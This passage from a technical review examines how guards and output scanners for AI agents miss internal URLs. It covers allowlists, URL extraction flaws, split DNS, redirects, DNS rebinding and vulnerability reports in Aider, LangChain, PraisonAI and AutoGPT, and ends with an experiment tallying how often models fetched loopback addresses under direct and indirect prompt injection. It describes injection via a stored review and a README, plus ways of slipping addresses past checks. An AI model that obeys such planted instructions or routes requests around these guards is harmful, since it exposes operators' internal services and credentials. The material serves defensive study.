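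Names without a dot, such as `payroll` or `redis`, may also be internal. Many office networks add the company's domain to short names, and container systems often let one service reach another by a one-word name. Such names rarely lead to a public website, but LM Studio's list does not cover them.

Some internal names can be recognised only from a list. agent_sdk's *security.rs*, part of a Rust library for building agents, blocks two names for Google's metadata service, `metadata.google.internal` and `metadata.goog`. The `.internal` rule would catch the first, but `metadata.goog` has no reserved ending and looks like a public host name.

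### When the address depends on who asks

A program has to look up any other name to determine whether it points to an internal or loopback address. A domain's owner can publish any address for it, including a loopback or private one. A comment in LM Studio's code gives the example of `attacker.example` with a DNS record for 127.0.0.1. The code in agent_sdk therefore looks up each name that passes its list and rejects the URL if any of the resulting addresses is loopback, private or link-local.

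A DNS lookup is slower than a text comparison. The Squid proxy labels rules on the destination name "fast" and rules on the destination address "slow", because it may have to suspend the request while it waits for DNS. The bigger difficulty is that the result depends on which DNS server the machine queries. Many organisations use split DNS, with one set of records for the public and another for their own network.

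Suppose a company has a wiki at `wiki.example.com`. Outside the company, DNS resolves the name to 203.0.113.20 (a documentation address standing in for a public one), where customers find a help page. The office resolver returns 10.0.0.5, where staff find the full wiki. The company's model traffic passes through a vendor's cloud gateway, while the fetcher runs in the office.

1. The model writes a tool call with the URL `https://wiki.example.com/export`.
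2. The gateway's scanner finds no reserved name. It fills in port 443, which satisfies all three port policies.
3. The scanner asks a public resolver and receives 203.0.113.20. This counts as public in the example, so the scanner passes the call.
4. The fetcher receives the same URL, asks the office resolver and gets 10.0.0.5.
5. The fetcher connects to port 443 on 10.0.0.5, inside the private block 10.0.0.0/8.

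Both resolvers gave correct answers, and neither answer changed, so this is not DNS rebinding. If the gateway repeated its lookup, it would still get the public address. Requiring `https` wouldn't help either, because the internal server can hold a valid certificate for the same name.

A scanner inside the office network can wrongly flag a URL as internal when the fetcher is outside that network. For example, an office gateway would look up `wiki.example.com`, get 10.0.0.5 and flag the URL, even if the fetcher belonged to an outside provider and could reach only the customers' help page.

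Some host names resolve only inside a company's network. If `payroll.example.com` has no public record, a gateway in the cloud gets no address to check. The code in agent_sdk blocks a URL when the lookup fails. This is safer than letting the URL through, because the names a gateway can't resolve include the internal ones that only the fetcher can reach. At a gateway, however, the same rule would also block every internal name that the agent legitimately needs.

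The company can reduce these errors by giving the gateway a list of the names it serves internally, just as it can supply its own address ranges. Without such a list, the lookup has to happen where the connection starts. The gateway could also send an approved address with the request. agent_sdk returns the addresses it has checked so that the calling code can use them. In the wiki example, the fetcher would then connect to the public help page, and the internal wiki would stay out of reach, even for staff. A gateway that forwards only the text of a tool call cannot pass the address on.

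An allowlist of names avoids part of the problem because the scanner doesn't need to classify unknown names. The design from agent.ceo gives each tool its own list and requires an exact match. A GitHub tool, for example, may contact `api.github.com` and two other named hosts. The allowlist in agent_sdk also accepts every subdomain of a listed domain, which is convenient for large public sites but risky for the company's own domain. If the company listed `example.com` so that an agent could read its public pages, `wiki.example.com` and `payroll.example.com` would also pass the name check.

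## What scanner code and documentation show

An allowlist can reject only the URLs that a scanner has found, and nothing in a model's reply marks where a URL begins or ends. Output scanners typically extract candidate URLs from the text, parse each one into its parts, check the parts against a policy, and then flag the output, mask the URL or block the whole response. The policy step includes all checks on addresses, ports and names, but many mistakes in published code happen earlier, during extraction.

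### OpenAI's URL Filter

OpenAI's Guardrails is a package of checks that developers wrap around calls to a model. According to documentation from mid-November 2025, one of these checks, *URL Filter*, uses regular expressions (patterns for matching text) to find URLs, domain names and IP addresses. It checks each URL's scheme, looks for embedded credentials and compares the host with an allowlist.

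If a model writes "The server is running at http://127.0.0.1:8000/status", the filter, under its default settings, finds the URL and blocks it because it permits only the `https` scheme. If the developer also permits `http`, the filter still blocks the URL, because the default allowlist is empty and an empty allowlist blocks every URL.

Because the filter uses an allowlist, it needs no special rule for private addresses. A blocklist has to contain every loopback and internal range, whereas an allowlist contains only the destinations the application needs. Unusual spellings of an address are also less of a risk. If the filter extracts `https://2130706433/` without recognising it as 127.0.0.1, it still blocks the URL because the host matches no entry. A blocklist filter that failed to recognise the address would let the URL through.

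The filter blocks URLs with embedded credentials by default, such as OpenAI's example `https://user:pass@malicious.com`. Text before the @ sign can imitate a trusted domain, and few legitimate links need credentials there.

Internal URLs can still pass if the developer's allow list includes them. OpenAI's sample configuration allows the private address 192.168.1.100. An entry can also be a whole range, such as 10.0.0.0/8, which covers nearly 16.8 million addresses. A permitted domain name might also resolve to a private address, and the documentation describes no DNS lookup that would catch this.

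If an allowlist entry for 127.0.0.1 covers every port, a developer who allows a test server on port 3000 also allows a Redis database on port 6379. OpenAI accepted full URLs with paths as entries in this version but did not define how the filter compares their ports and paths.

ByteChef's *URLs*, the documentation for a similar filter in a workflow automation platform, specifies more exactly what each entry covers. An entry that consists only of a host covers every port and path on it. The entry `http://localhost:5173` covers only that port, and `example.com/docs` covers `/docs` and anything under `/docs/`, but not `/documents`. A developer who needs one local server can limit the entry to that server by including its port.

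By default, `example.com` covers only itself and `www.example.com` in OpenAI's filter, though developers can change this setting. ByteChef's filter defaults to treating `example.com` as covering every subdomain too, as agent_sdk's allowlist does.

An allowlist effectively stops requests to internal addresses but doesn't identify them. It rejects both a phishing site and the cloud metadata service simply because neither is on the list. A security team that wants an alert when a model writes a metadata address still needs the range tests. The default also makes the filter unusable for an agent that reads arbitrary web pages, since somebody would have to list every site in advance.

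### A filter that skips bare addresses

ByteChef's filter also starts with an empty allowlist, so it rejects every URL it finds, but it finds fewer of them. It detects anything with a scheme followed by `://` and a few forms such as `javascript:` and `mailto:`, but not bare IP addresses or host names without a scheme. An earlier version of ByteChef's *URLs* listed `https://10.0.0.1` as a form that the filter scans and said that the filter ignores bare IPv4 addresses in prose.

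Whether this gap matters depends on how the text is used. The sentence "the printer is at 10.0.0.1" is harmless in a chat reply, but some programs add a missing `http://` and would turn the unchecked address into a request. ByteChef recommends a separate keyword or regular-expression rule for bare addresses. A tool that receives the text can also refuse any URL without a scheme.

The filter rejects any URL that it finds but can't parse. Its address ranges cover only IPv4, so it also rejects any URL with an IPv6 host unless an entry names that host.

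A developer can choose a version of the filter that reports a violation or one that replaces each rejected URL with the text `<URL>`. Masking works well in a chat reply, because the reader still gets the rest of the answer. It is less useful in a tool call, because the tool would receive `<URL>` as its argument and probably fail. Rejecting the call with a clear error would be better.

### Where extraction goes wrong

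LangChain's *detect_url* documents a URL extractor in a library for building applications on language models. The extractor belongs to a module for redacting personal information, not preventing SSRF, but both tasks require extracting URLs. Supermodel Tools' *detect_url()* reproduces the source code.

The function uses two patterns. The first matches `http://` or `https://` and everything up to the next space or excluded character. The second matches a dotted host without a scheme, but only if the host starts with `www.` or a path immediately follows it. According to a comment in the code, this condition reduces false positives from names such as "example.com" in prose.

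Applying the two patterns to internal targets gives these results:

| Text in the output | What the function extracts |
|---|---|
| `http://127.0.0.1:8000/status` | The whole URL |
| `127.0.0.1/status` | The whole text |
| `127.0.0.1:8000/status` | Nothing |
| `localhost:8000/status` | Nothing |
| `http://[::1]:8000/status` | Nothing |
| `(see http://10.0.0.5)` | `http://10.0.0.5)` |

In the third row, the port separates the host from the path, so the second pattern's condition fails. In the fourth, `localhost` contains no dot. The fifth row fails because the first pattern excludes square brackets, which a URL needs around an IPv6 address. WSO2's *URL Guardrail*, the documentation for a check in an API gateway, gives a pattern that also excludes square brackets, so it misses these URLs too.

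The last row shows a different kind of error, in which the function finds the URL but includes the closing parenthesis. The host becomes `10.0.0.5)`, which isn't a valid IP address, so a scanner may treat it as an unknown host name and never check whether the address is in a private range. An allowlist would block this URL anyway, but it would also block a permitted URL extracted with the same mistake, such as `https://example.com)`.

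Stripping all punctuation from the end of a URL can remove characters that belong to it. The documentation for Linkify, a Rust library for finding links, gives the example of a Wikipedia address ending in `Link_(The_Legend_of_Zelda)`, where the final parenthesis is part of the URL.

Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Unicode Link Detection and Formatting*, set out a standard method for finding the end of a URL. It assigns every character to a class and reads forward from the end of the host, remembering the last position where the link could safely end:

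- Letters and similar characters extend the link.
- A space ends it.
- Sentence punctuation, such as a full stop or an exclamation mark, belongs to the link only if more link characters follow. In "See abc.com?def!" the exclamation mark is outside the link, but in "See abc.com?def!ghi" it is inside.
- A closing bracket belongs to the link only if it matches an opening bracket earlier in the same part of the URL.

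The method assumes that the program has already parsed the host. A parenthesis can't be part of a domain name, so the host in `(see http://10.0.0.5)` should end before the closing parenthesis.

Errors after the host usually matter less for detecting internal URLs. The Unicode Consortium's announcement of *UTS #58* (2026) describes a common email program that stops midway through a URL containing Greek letters. A scanner with that fault would still have the host, which is all it needs for a range test. It could misjudge the URL only if its policy depended on the path.

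Code that turns text into clickable links can also miss `localhost` URLs. Under the rules in Davis and Scherer, software must not create a link for a domain that nobody could register, such as `localhost`. Bynens, who wanted a regular expression for a public link-shortening service, likewise specified that `http://localhost/` should not match. That is safe for a shortening service, where a URL that fails to match gets no short link, but a scanner that used the same expression to extract URLs would let the URL through unchecked.

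Some URLs are split up or incomplete in the output. A coding agent might store `127.0.0.1` in a variable and join it to a port and path several lines later. A scanner that looks for bare addresses, as OpenAI's does, might find that address, but it cannot if the program reads the host from a configuration file.

Templates cause the same difficulty. DripDrop, a software library that isn't specific to language models, sends requests to URLs that may contain template variables. A variable can change the host, so the library's guard checks the URL when somebody saves it and again after the variables are filled in. The general remedy is to check the finished URL, which may exist only inside the code that fetches it.

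### Prose compared with tool arguments

Most of these errors don't occur when the URL is in a tool argument because, as Davis and Scherer point out, structured data makes clear where the URL starts and ends. The scanner decodes the JSON, takes the value of the `url` field and parses it. It has to decode the JSON first because JSON allows escaped versions of ordinary characters, so a search of the raw text could miss an address.

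Yoker, a Python package with web tools for agents, has one check for free-text search queries and another for URL arguments, so its source code allows a direct comparison of the two.

The query check removes invisible characters, which could otherwise break up an address. It then searches for dotted IPv4 addresses, decodes any percent-encoded text and searches again. It also looks for addresses written as a single number, either in hexadecimal after `0x` or as 8 to 12 decimal digits. If the number is below 2³², the code converts it to a dotted address and tests it against a list of private ranges. This catches 2130706433, the decimal form of 127.0.0.1.

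However, most long numbers in ordinary text are not addresses. The largest signed 32-bit integer, 2147483647, often comes up in programming questions. The decimal rule converts it to 127.255.255.255 and blocks the search. A Los Angeles phone number with area code 213, written as ten digits without spaces, also converts to a loopback address. The check also rejects any query containing the word "localhost", so an agent can't search for help with a localhost error.

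The query check also mishandles IPv6. A comment in the code lists `::1` as a supported form, but the pattern can start a match only at a word boundary. There is no word boundary between a space or an opening bracket and a colon, so the pattern misses `::1` in both positions. In a longer address that ends in `::1`, the pattern matches only the ending and reports loopback, even if the full address is public.

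Yoker's URL check avoids these problems by parsing the argument and testing only the host. It finds the IPv6 loopback address in `http://[::1]:8000/status` and ignores the number in `https://example.com/item/2147483647` because that number is part of the path. The query check would block the second string.

The URL check needs no special rule for decimal addresses. Python's address library rejects the text `2130706433`, so the code treats it as a hostname and passes it to the operating system's lookup routine. On many systems, that routine converts it to 127.0.0.1, which the code blocks.

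If a hostname lookup fails, Yoker allows the URL, whereas agent_sdk blocks it. Allowing it does little harm when the check and the fetcher use the same resolver, since the fetcher's own lookup will usually fail too. Blocking is safer at a gateway outside the organisation's network.

A separate tool with a `url` field is easier to check than a general command tool that can also fetch pages. If a tool accepts a shell command or a block of code, the scanner has to extract the URL from that text, which raises all the same problems as extracting URLs from other free text.

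### Checking tool calls on the user's machine

BeforeWire's *Local action firewall for AI agents* (2026) describes a proxy that runs on the same computer as the agent. It receives the model's responses and checks tool calls before the agent executes them, using fixed rules and no second model. One group of rules, `suspicious_url`, offers optional domain allowlists and "direct-IP checks".

The project's README does not define the direct-IP check, which presumably flags any URL whose host is a numeric address. Such a rule is simple and would catch both `http://10.0.0.5/` and the metadata address without a list of ranges. It would also flag numeric public addresses and miss `http://localhost:8000/` unless another rule covered names. The rule might suit an agent that only reads public sites, since ordinary web pages rarely have numeric hosts, but a coding agent would trigger it whenever it opened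 its own test server at 127.0.0.1.

A proxy on the agent's computer usually shares the agent's loopback address and DNS settings, at least if the tools also run there, so it has a better basis for judging a URL than a remote gateway does. BeforeWire's web page *AI agent execution control* says that its product "gates agent actions, not packets". If the product approves a script that later connects to an internal address, there is no further tool call to check.

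The code and documentation show how the scanner is designed but give little evidence of how it performs in use. The project's code repository dates from June 2026, and a listing from one day later shows no stars, which are the usual sign of interest from other developers.

### Streamed output

Many applications stream a model's response, displaying it in small chunks as the model generates it, so a URL can be split across chunks. If one chunk ends with `http://127.0.` and the next starts with `0.1:8000/status`, a scanner that checks each chunk separately never checks the complete address.

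A partial URL can also look acceptable. Suppose `example.com` is on the allowlist and a chunk ends with `https://example.com`. If the next chunk begins with `.internal/`, the full host is `example.com.internal`, a private name, and a scanner that approved the first chunk would have approved the wrong host.

Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes the most cautious solution. Its gateway scanner looks for sensitive data, but the streaming problem is the same. When response scanning is on, the gateway holds back the entire response until the model has finished, then scans and releases it. If a response takes 20 seconds to generate, the user waits at least that long for text that would otherwise have started to appear almost immediately.

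BeforeWire passes streamed text through and holds back only tool calls. This adds very little delay, because an application can't run a tool until it has the complete arguments. But a URL in the text reaches the user before any check that needs the complete response can run. If the chat interface loads images automatically, the user's browser may request an internal address from a streamed image tag.

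A scanner could also combine the two approaches by releasing ordinary text as it arrives and holding back anything that might be the start of a URL until a space or another character ends it. The delay would then be the time needed to generate one URL. The scanner would have to recognise the start of a URL correctly, which is hardest when the URL has no scheme.

If the policy is set to flag, Cloudflare records the scanner's finding but still returns the original response, so an application that ignores the warning will run any tool call in it. If the policy is set to block, the gateway discards the response and returns an error.

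Cloudflare does not rescan cached responses, even if the operator has tightened the rules since the first scan. If an operator adds a rule for newly assigned internal addresses, a cached response containing one of them could still reach users until the cache entry expires. Operators can make new requests skip the cache when a rule change must take effect immediately.

### Scanners that test a different property

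Some URL scanners are designed for other threats, and their names can suggest more protection than the scanners provide. Protect AI's *Malicious URLs Scanner*, part of the LLM Guard scanning library, uses a trained classifier to estimate whether a URL leads to malware or phishing. It compares a score between 0 and 1 with a threshold (0.7 in the sample code).

Most malicious websites are public, and an internal address usually belongs to a legitimate service. The classifier would be correct to give `http://10.0.0.5/` a low score, since nothing in its text suggests phishing, but a request to it could still expose a company's payroll database. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the score doesn't measure whether an address is internal. An application that faces both risks needs both the classifier and an IP range test.

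Other scanners check whether links work. They are meant to catch invented or broken links, which are common in model output. Protect AI's *URL Reachability Scanner* sends a request to each URL in the output and flags those that don't return a successful response. Guardrails AI's *Endpoint Is Reachable* (2024) works similarly.

A reachability test gives the wrong result for internal URLs. If the scanner runs inside a company network and the model writes the address of a working internal service, the service responds and the URL passes. The scanner also sends the request that an SSRF check is supposed to prevent. On the TicketOracle server, a reachability scanner that used GET could delete a record while checking a link.

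WSO2 reduces this risk by sending a HEAD request, which retrieves only the response headers and normally changes nothing on the server. It also offers a mode that performs a DNS lookup without contacting the website. Both modes would still pass an internal name that resolves and responds. Any of these scanners should test a URL's address first and contact the URL only if the address passes.

### Missing error rates

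Documentation describes what developers intend their software to do, but it seldom includes a false positive or false negative rate. Protect AI, for example, reports average processing times of 11 to 143 milliseconds on different machines for its malicious-URL scanner, but no accuracy figures.

The underlying classifier's developer, DunnBC22, reports an accuracy of 73% in *codebert-base-Malicious_URLs*. Recall, the share of each class that the model identifies correctly, averages only 44% when every class counts equally. The gap suggests that the model does much better on common classes than on rare ones. DunnBC22 trained the model for a single pass through the data and describes it as a demonstration of personal skill. The figures come from the model's own evaluation set, so they don't measure how LLM Guard performs on URLs that language models write or on internal addresses.

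Even simple feature descriptions can be unreliable. The README for OpenAI's Guardrails package, which is labelled a preview, lists the URL Filter as offering an "allowlist/blocklist", but the filter's documented parameters include only an allowlist. Behaviour also changes between versions. The earlier ByteChef filter did not match an internationalised host name with its ASCII form, while the current one converts both before comparing them.

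Developers can measure some of this themselves with OpenAI's evaluation tool, which takes sample texts labeled with the guardrails they should trigger and compares the labels with the results. For internal URLs, the samples should include loopback and private addresses in several spellings, with and without schemes, at the ends of sentences and inside tool calls. They should also include harmless text that a pattern could mistake for an address, such as phone numbers and large integers.

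## What vulnerability reports show about missed addresses

A developer's own test samples cover only the mistakes the developer thought of. Vulnerability reports describe mistakes that somebody found in working software, and they usually include the affected versions, the cause and the fix. Many reports have a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

A report can show that a particular version of a program let a certain kind of address through, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the URLs the program judged correctly or the flaws in programs nobody examined. The number of known flaws also depends on how people look for them. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, compared three auditing tools on Aider, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. One tool found no genuine vulnerabilities of any kind, another found three, and the researchers'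 own tool, AgentLens, found eight. AgentLens found 44 across five coding agents, but Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many remain undiscovered. In a test on 20 publicly known flaws in another agent, OpenClaw, it missed five.

### No address check

One of the eight flaws in Aider is an SSRF. When a user's instruction contains a URL, Aider extracts it, asks the user to confirm, and passes it to a built-in web scraper. The code never checks whether the URL leads to an internal address. In the audit, a README file in the project presented a cloud metadata URL as the source of some internal documentation, and the instruction was for Aider to fetch it. Aider sent the request after the confirmation.

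The confirmation prompt didn't help because it relied on the user to recognise the address. Few people know what 169.254.169.254 is, and the README had already described it as something harmless. Such a prompt would be more useful if the program checked the address first and told the user that it belonged to a metadata service.

A scanner that reads only model output could also have missed this URL, although it was an ordinary address literal. Aider's code took it from the user's instruction, so the model didn't have to write it. A range test in the scraper would work wherever the URL came from.

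The Aider case is better evidence of a missing check than of a practical attack. The testers wrote both the README and the instruction, and the instruction asked for the metadata URL. A stranger who controlled only the README would still have to get the user or the model to request that URL. Lv and colleagues report attempted requests to the metadata service, but they do not report that Aider obtained any credentials.

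GitLab's *CVE-2026-10177* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, places the flaw in a different location, a call to `requests.get` in the file `api_docs.py`. According to Lv and colleagues, Aider wrote that file during the audit, when the testers asked for a function to fetch the documentation. The new function didn't check addresses either.

Requests to internal addresses can therefore come from Aider's scraper or from the code that Aider writes for the user's project. A check in the scraper would not affect that code, which may run much later, without any tool call that contains the URL. Egress control on the machine that runs the code can cover both.

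Aider's users could not upgrade to a fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-10177* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, still listed the proposed fix as awaiting acceptance when it was last updated on 7 August 2026.

### Text tests that accept too much

Some programs check a URL only for certain characters. Ji, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ARTEMIS*, found an example in CommentLuv 3.0.4, a PHP web application that requests a visitor's URL if it contains the word "blogspot". The developers presumably wanted to limit requests to blogs on the Blogspot service.

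But the word can appear anywhere in the URL, including in a host name unrelated to Blogspot. Any domain owner can create such a name and point it to 127.0.0.1 in DNS. CommentLuv would then accept the URL and connect to the server it runs on.

The fix is to parse the URL and compare whole dot-separated parts of the host name with the permitted domain. The visitor then can't choose a name whose DNS records they control, unless the permitted domain lets users set DNS records.

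Ji and colleagues used Artemis, a program that analyses source code without running it, to find the flaw. Artemis marks data from a visitor as untrusted and follows it through the code to any function that sends a request. It also checks whether the conditions along the way would stop an attacker's URL. Here the code only required that the URL not be empty and that it contain the word, so Artemis reported the path as exploitable.

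Artemis found 106 SSRF flaws in 250 PHP applications, 35 of them new. Developers confirmed 24 of the new ones, which received CVE numbers. This is good evidence that missing and inadequate checks are a recurring problem in web applications. But the total counts flaws in source code, and one application can contain several, so it doesn't show what share of internal URLs a typical filter misses.

LangChain made a similar mistake in `RecursiveUrlLoader`, a crawler that starts from one web page and follows its links. A default setting was supposed to keep the crawler on the same site. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026) reports that the code only checked whether each new URL started with the same characters as the original. A host name can start with `example.com` but belong to a different domain, so the crawler could still leave the site.

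The crawler also had no rule against private or reserved addresses, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26019*. A link on a crawled page could lead it to `localhost` or the metadata service. These links came from web pages, not a model, so an output scanner would again have had nothing to inspect.

LangChain fixed both problems in version 1.1.14 of the package. The new code compares origins (the scheme, host and port together) and checks the address before the first request. The timing of this check mattered because the crawler could make further requests after the first.

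### Gaps in the range list

A program can parse a URL correctly and still have an incomplete list of internal addresses. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes two such gaps in Fawcett's own software, which records how an existing application behaves so that a coding agent can rebuild it. The software's optional network interface has an SSRF guard, which Fawcett tested by attacking a running server, since code that looks correct may not work as intended.

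The guard missed IPv4-mapped IPv6 addresses. Its rules for private IPv4 ranges were sound, but the code never applied them to these addresses because it didn't extract the embedded IPv4 address. As a result, a loopback address in mapped form passed. The fix is to extract the IPv4 address before applying the rules.

The other gap was that the list omitted 100.64.0.0/10, the shared carrier address space. Adding the range fixes this. In the report, Fawcett corrects his earlier claim that the range overlaps with the usual metadata address. The range does contain Alibaba's metadata address, so the gap can expose credentials on Alibaba's cloud.

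A developer can easily find both gaps by taking one address from every block in IANA's registries, writing it in each form the parser accepts, and checking whether the guard rejects it. The test should also include addresses from the edges of each block, because a wrong mask often works for addresses in the middle. Fawcett describes a fix for a separate flaw involving file paths, but not for the two address gaps.

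The evidence comes from one developer testing his own tool, and he marked the report as superseded in October 2026. His published corrections don't affect the two address findings, but one is relevant to any guard. A script meant to block certain file edits had crashed every time it ran, and the software treated the crash as a non-blocking error. The shipped software did not enforce the rule until Fawcett changed the code on 22 September 2026.

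An address guard could fail in the same way, even with a complete range list. To prevent this, the system should refuse the request if the check crashes. Operators should also periodically send a known internal address through the installed system, because testing the checking function alone won't show whether the system runs it properly.

### Errors in shared libraries

Many developers use a library function to check whether an address is private instead of writing range tests themselves. An error in that function affects every scanner that uses it, and a reviewer who reads only the scanner's code is unlikely to notice it.

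Python's standard `ipaddress` module parsed some IPv4 addresses incorrectly. According to *CVE-2021-29921*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database, Python 3.8.0 began accepting leading zeros in these addresses. The module dropped the zeros and read the remaining digits as decimal instead of octal.

A scanner using the affected module could read an address that starts with `012` as starting with 12 and approve it as public. A fetcher that reads `012` as octal would interpret it as 10 and connect to the internal network.

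Python Security's *ipaddress leading zeros in IPv4 address* lists Python 3.7 and earlier as unaffected, so an operator could introduce the flaw by upgrading Python without changing the scanner. Two people reported the flaw on 30 March 2021. Python 3.9.5 fixed it 34 days later, but the 3.8 series had no fix until version 3.8.12, 153 days after the report.

Updating Python removes this particular error. Rejecting every nonstandard IPv4 spelling before calling the library protects against similar ones.

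A second error in the same module concerned the address ranges themselves, so rejecting unusual spellings would not have prevented it. *[CVE-2024-4032] Incorrect IPv4 and IPv6 private ranges* (Larson, 2024), published in June 2024, reports that the module incorrectly classified some addresses as private or globally reachable because its built-in information did not match the latest IANA registries. Python 3.12.4 updated that information.

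A scanner that relies on such a function uses a copy of the registry that is only as recent as its installed Python. A developer can update Python regularly and keep a short list of ranges that the scanner must always block, whatever the library returns. Tests should check the library against the current registry, because expected answers generated by the library would repeat its errors.

The `ip` package for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, shows how difficult it can be to repair an address classifier one spelling at a time. *CVE-2023-42282*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that versions before 1.1.9 classified some internal addresses as public, such as a loopback address written with a hexadecimal number and fewer than four parts.

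The fix was incomplete. OSV's *CVE-2024-29415* (2024) lists several other spellings that versions up to 2.0.1 still classified as public, including shortened IPv4 addresses, octal numbers, the IPv6 loopback address with unnecessary zeros, and a mapped address that mixes capital and lower-case letters. Most are ordinary loopback or private addresses once a program converts them to numbers.

Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting ip package, versions* (2024) states that no fixed version exists, and that the package's separate functions for private and loopback addresses are also unsafe for guarding requests. Developers can't solve this by upgrading, so they should replace the package with a library that parses the address fully before classifying it. The replacement should return an error for text it can't parse, because a function that returns only "public" or "not public" can't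 safely report uncertainty.

These reports concern the library functions, and not every program that includes the package is vulnerable. Some programs may use it only to display an address, not for a security check. Counting the programs that depend on the package would therefore overstate the number of faulty SSRF checks.

### Host names that the guard never looks up

A scanner that classifies address literals perfectly can still miss internal URLs if it passes every host name without looking it up. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-vxgj-xg5c-p4h7* (18 June 2026) describes this flaw in PraisonAI, a Python package for building agents. The package's web tools shared a guard that recognised numeric addresses in several spellings but never looked up host names in DNS.

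The guard treated a host name as harmless even if its DNS record contained an internal or loopback address, and the tool then connected to that address. The record didn't have to change between the check and the request. A company's normal internal names would also pass, so the name didn't have to belong to an attacker.

After an earlier report, the developers extended the guard to recognize more numeric spellings of addresses, including decimal and hexadecimal forms, but did not add the host name lookup it needed. According to a comment in the code, the function returned true when a host name resolved to an internal target, but the function did not resolve names. A reviewer who trusted the comment could easily have concluded that the tool was protected.

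PraisonAI's file tools already worked correctly, looking up the host name and checking every address that DNS returned, but its web tools used the flawed guard. The flaw affected several page-scraping functions and a feature that fetches a URL when a user mentions it in a message. Version 1.6.59 fixed it. A single checking function for all the tools would make this kind of inconsistency less likely.

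GitLab rates the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10. The score reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage an attack could cause, not how many attacks have occurred.

Even if an output scanner looks up names from the fetcher's network position, the result is valid only for the URL it checked and only at that moment. A redirect can later send the fetcher to a different URL, and DNS rebinding can change the address that the name resolves to.

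### Redirects after the check

LangChain's crawler is a well-documented example of the redirect problem. The fix in version 1.1.14 checked only the first URL. On 25 February 2026, two weeks after GitLab published the original flaw, GitHub's *GHSA-MPHV-75CG-56WG* (2026) reported that a redirect could bypass the new check.

The failure happens in this order:

1. The crawler receives a URL for a public website.
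2. Its guard checks the URL and approves it.
3. The crawler sends a request to the public website.
4. The website responds with a redirect to an internal address.
5. The crawler's HTTP function follows the redirect automatically, without returning to the guard.
6. The internal service receives the request and may return data to the crawler.

The guard's decision at step 2 was correct, since the URL it checked led to a public website. The internal address first appeared at step 4, in the website's response, so improving URL extraction, address parsing or the range list would not have revealed it earlier.

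A scanner could visit the website in advance and follow its redirects, but the result wouldn't be reliable because the website can return an ordinary page to the scanner and a redirect to the fetcher a second later.

Blocking every public site that redirects isn't practical either, because websites commonly redirect visitors from `http` to `https` or from an old page to a new one. The text of a URL doesn't show whether the server will send a redirect, or what kind.

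LangChain fixed the crawler in version 1.1.18 by turning off automatic redirects. The code now reads each redirect's destination and checks it with the same function it uses for the original URL before making the next request. It also limits the number of redirects to prevent an endless loop. The fix had to be in the code that makes the requests, because that is where the new destination is available.

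### DNS rebinding

In DNS rebinding, the URL stays the same, but its host name leads to a different address when the fetcher connects than when the URL was checked. NVD's *CVE-2025-31490* documents a flaw that allowed this in AutoGPT, a platform for creating and running AI agents. Unlike PraisonAI, AutoGPT looked up host names and rejected internal addresses, but it looked up each name once for the check and again for the connection.

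DNS answers include a time to live (TTL), which specifies how long a program or DNS resolver may keep the answer before asking again. With a TTL of zero, the second lookup can produce a new answer almost immediately. The following timeline uses an invented host name and, for the public address, one reserved for documentation:

| Moment | What happens | Address of `feed.example.net` |
|---|---|---|
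| 1 | The guard looks up the name | 203.0.113.20 |
| 2 | The guard classifies the address as public and approves the URL | 203.0.113.20 |
| 3 | The first answer expires because its TTL is zero | No stored answer |
| 4 | The HTTP library looks up the name again | 10.0.0.5 |
| 5 | The library connects without another check | 10.0.0.5 |

Someone who controls the domain's DNS server can give the guard one address and the HTTP library another. Unlike with split DNS, this can happen even when both run on the same machine and use the same resolver.

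Looking up the name several times before approving it doesn't prevent the attack, because the DNS server can return a public address for every check and an internal or loopback address for the connection. Rejecting short TTLs would also be unreliable, since legitimate services use them to move traffic quickly between servers, and an answer with a longer TTL can still expire between the check and the connection.

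Requiring `https` would stop some of these requests. The internal server is unlikely to have a valid certificate for the attacker's host name, so a fetcher that checks certificates would end the connection. But many fetchers accept `http`, and the cloud metadata service normally uses it.

Checking every redirect does not prevent DNS rebinding, because each new URL may require another lookup, and the address can change between the check and the connection. To prevent this, the fetcher has to connect to the exact address it checked.

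AutoGPT fixed its flaw in version 0.6.1. An output scanner can't make an equivalent fix on its own, because it approves text and another program does the final lookup.

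## What controlled experiments measure

Controlled experiments can produce the error rates that vulnerability reports lack, because researchers choose the inputs and count every attempt. No published benchmark appears to measure how often scanners detect internal URLs in model output. The closest experiments measure how often models request such URLs, how rarely web developers check them, where URL parsers disagree, and how well filters catch other dangerous tool calls.

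### How often models request a loopback address

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran the most relevant experiment in April 2026, using their TicketOracle application. Its public part, with the chat and the concert data, is at 192.168.10.74, and its administrative interface is at 127.0.0.1. The application reaches its language model through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, so the researchers could switch models without changing anything else.

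In four direct scenarios, the attacker types instructions into the chat:

- Port probing: the model requests a particular port on 127.0.0.1, and its reply reveals whether a service is listening there.
- Data leak: the model requests a protected page and repeats the users' details in its reply.
- State change: the model requests a URL that deletes a record, then reports the confirmation.
- Blind request: the model requests a URL that also changes data but returns an empty response.

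In the indirect scenario, the attacker stores a concert review containing hidden instructions. An ordinary user later asks about the concert, and the model reads the review through its own tool.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian wrote two versions of the system prompt. One placed no limits on URLs. The other, the hardened version, listed the permitted URL patterns and event identifiers and told the model to refuse anything else. No code enforced this allowlist, so the tool would still fetch any URL the model passed to it.

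The researchers ran ten trials for each model and scenario. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten. Only the trials in the last column used the hardened prompt.

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Indirect | Indirect, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
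| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

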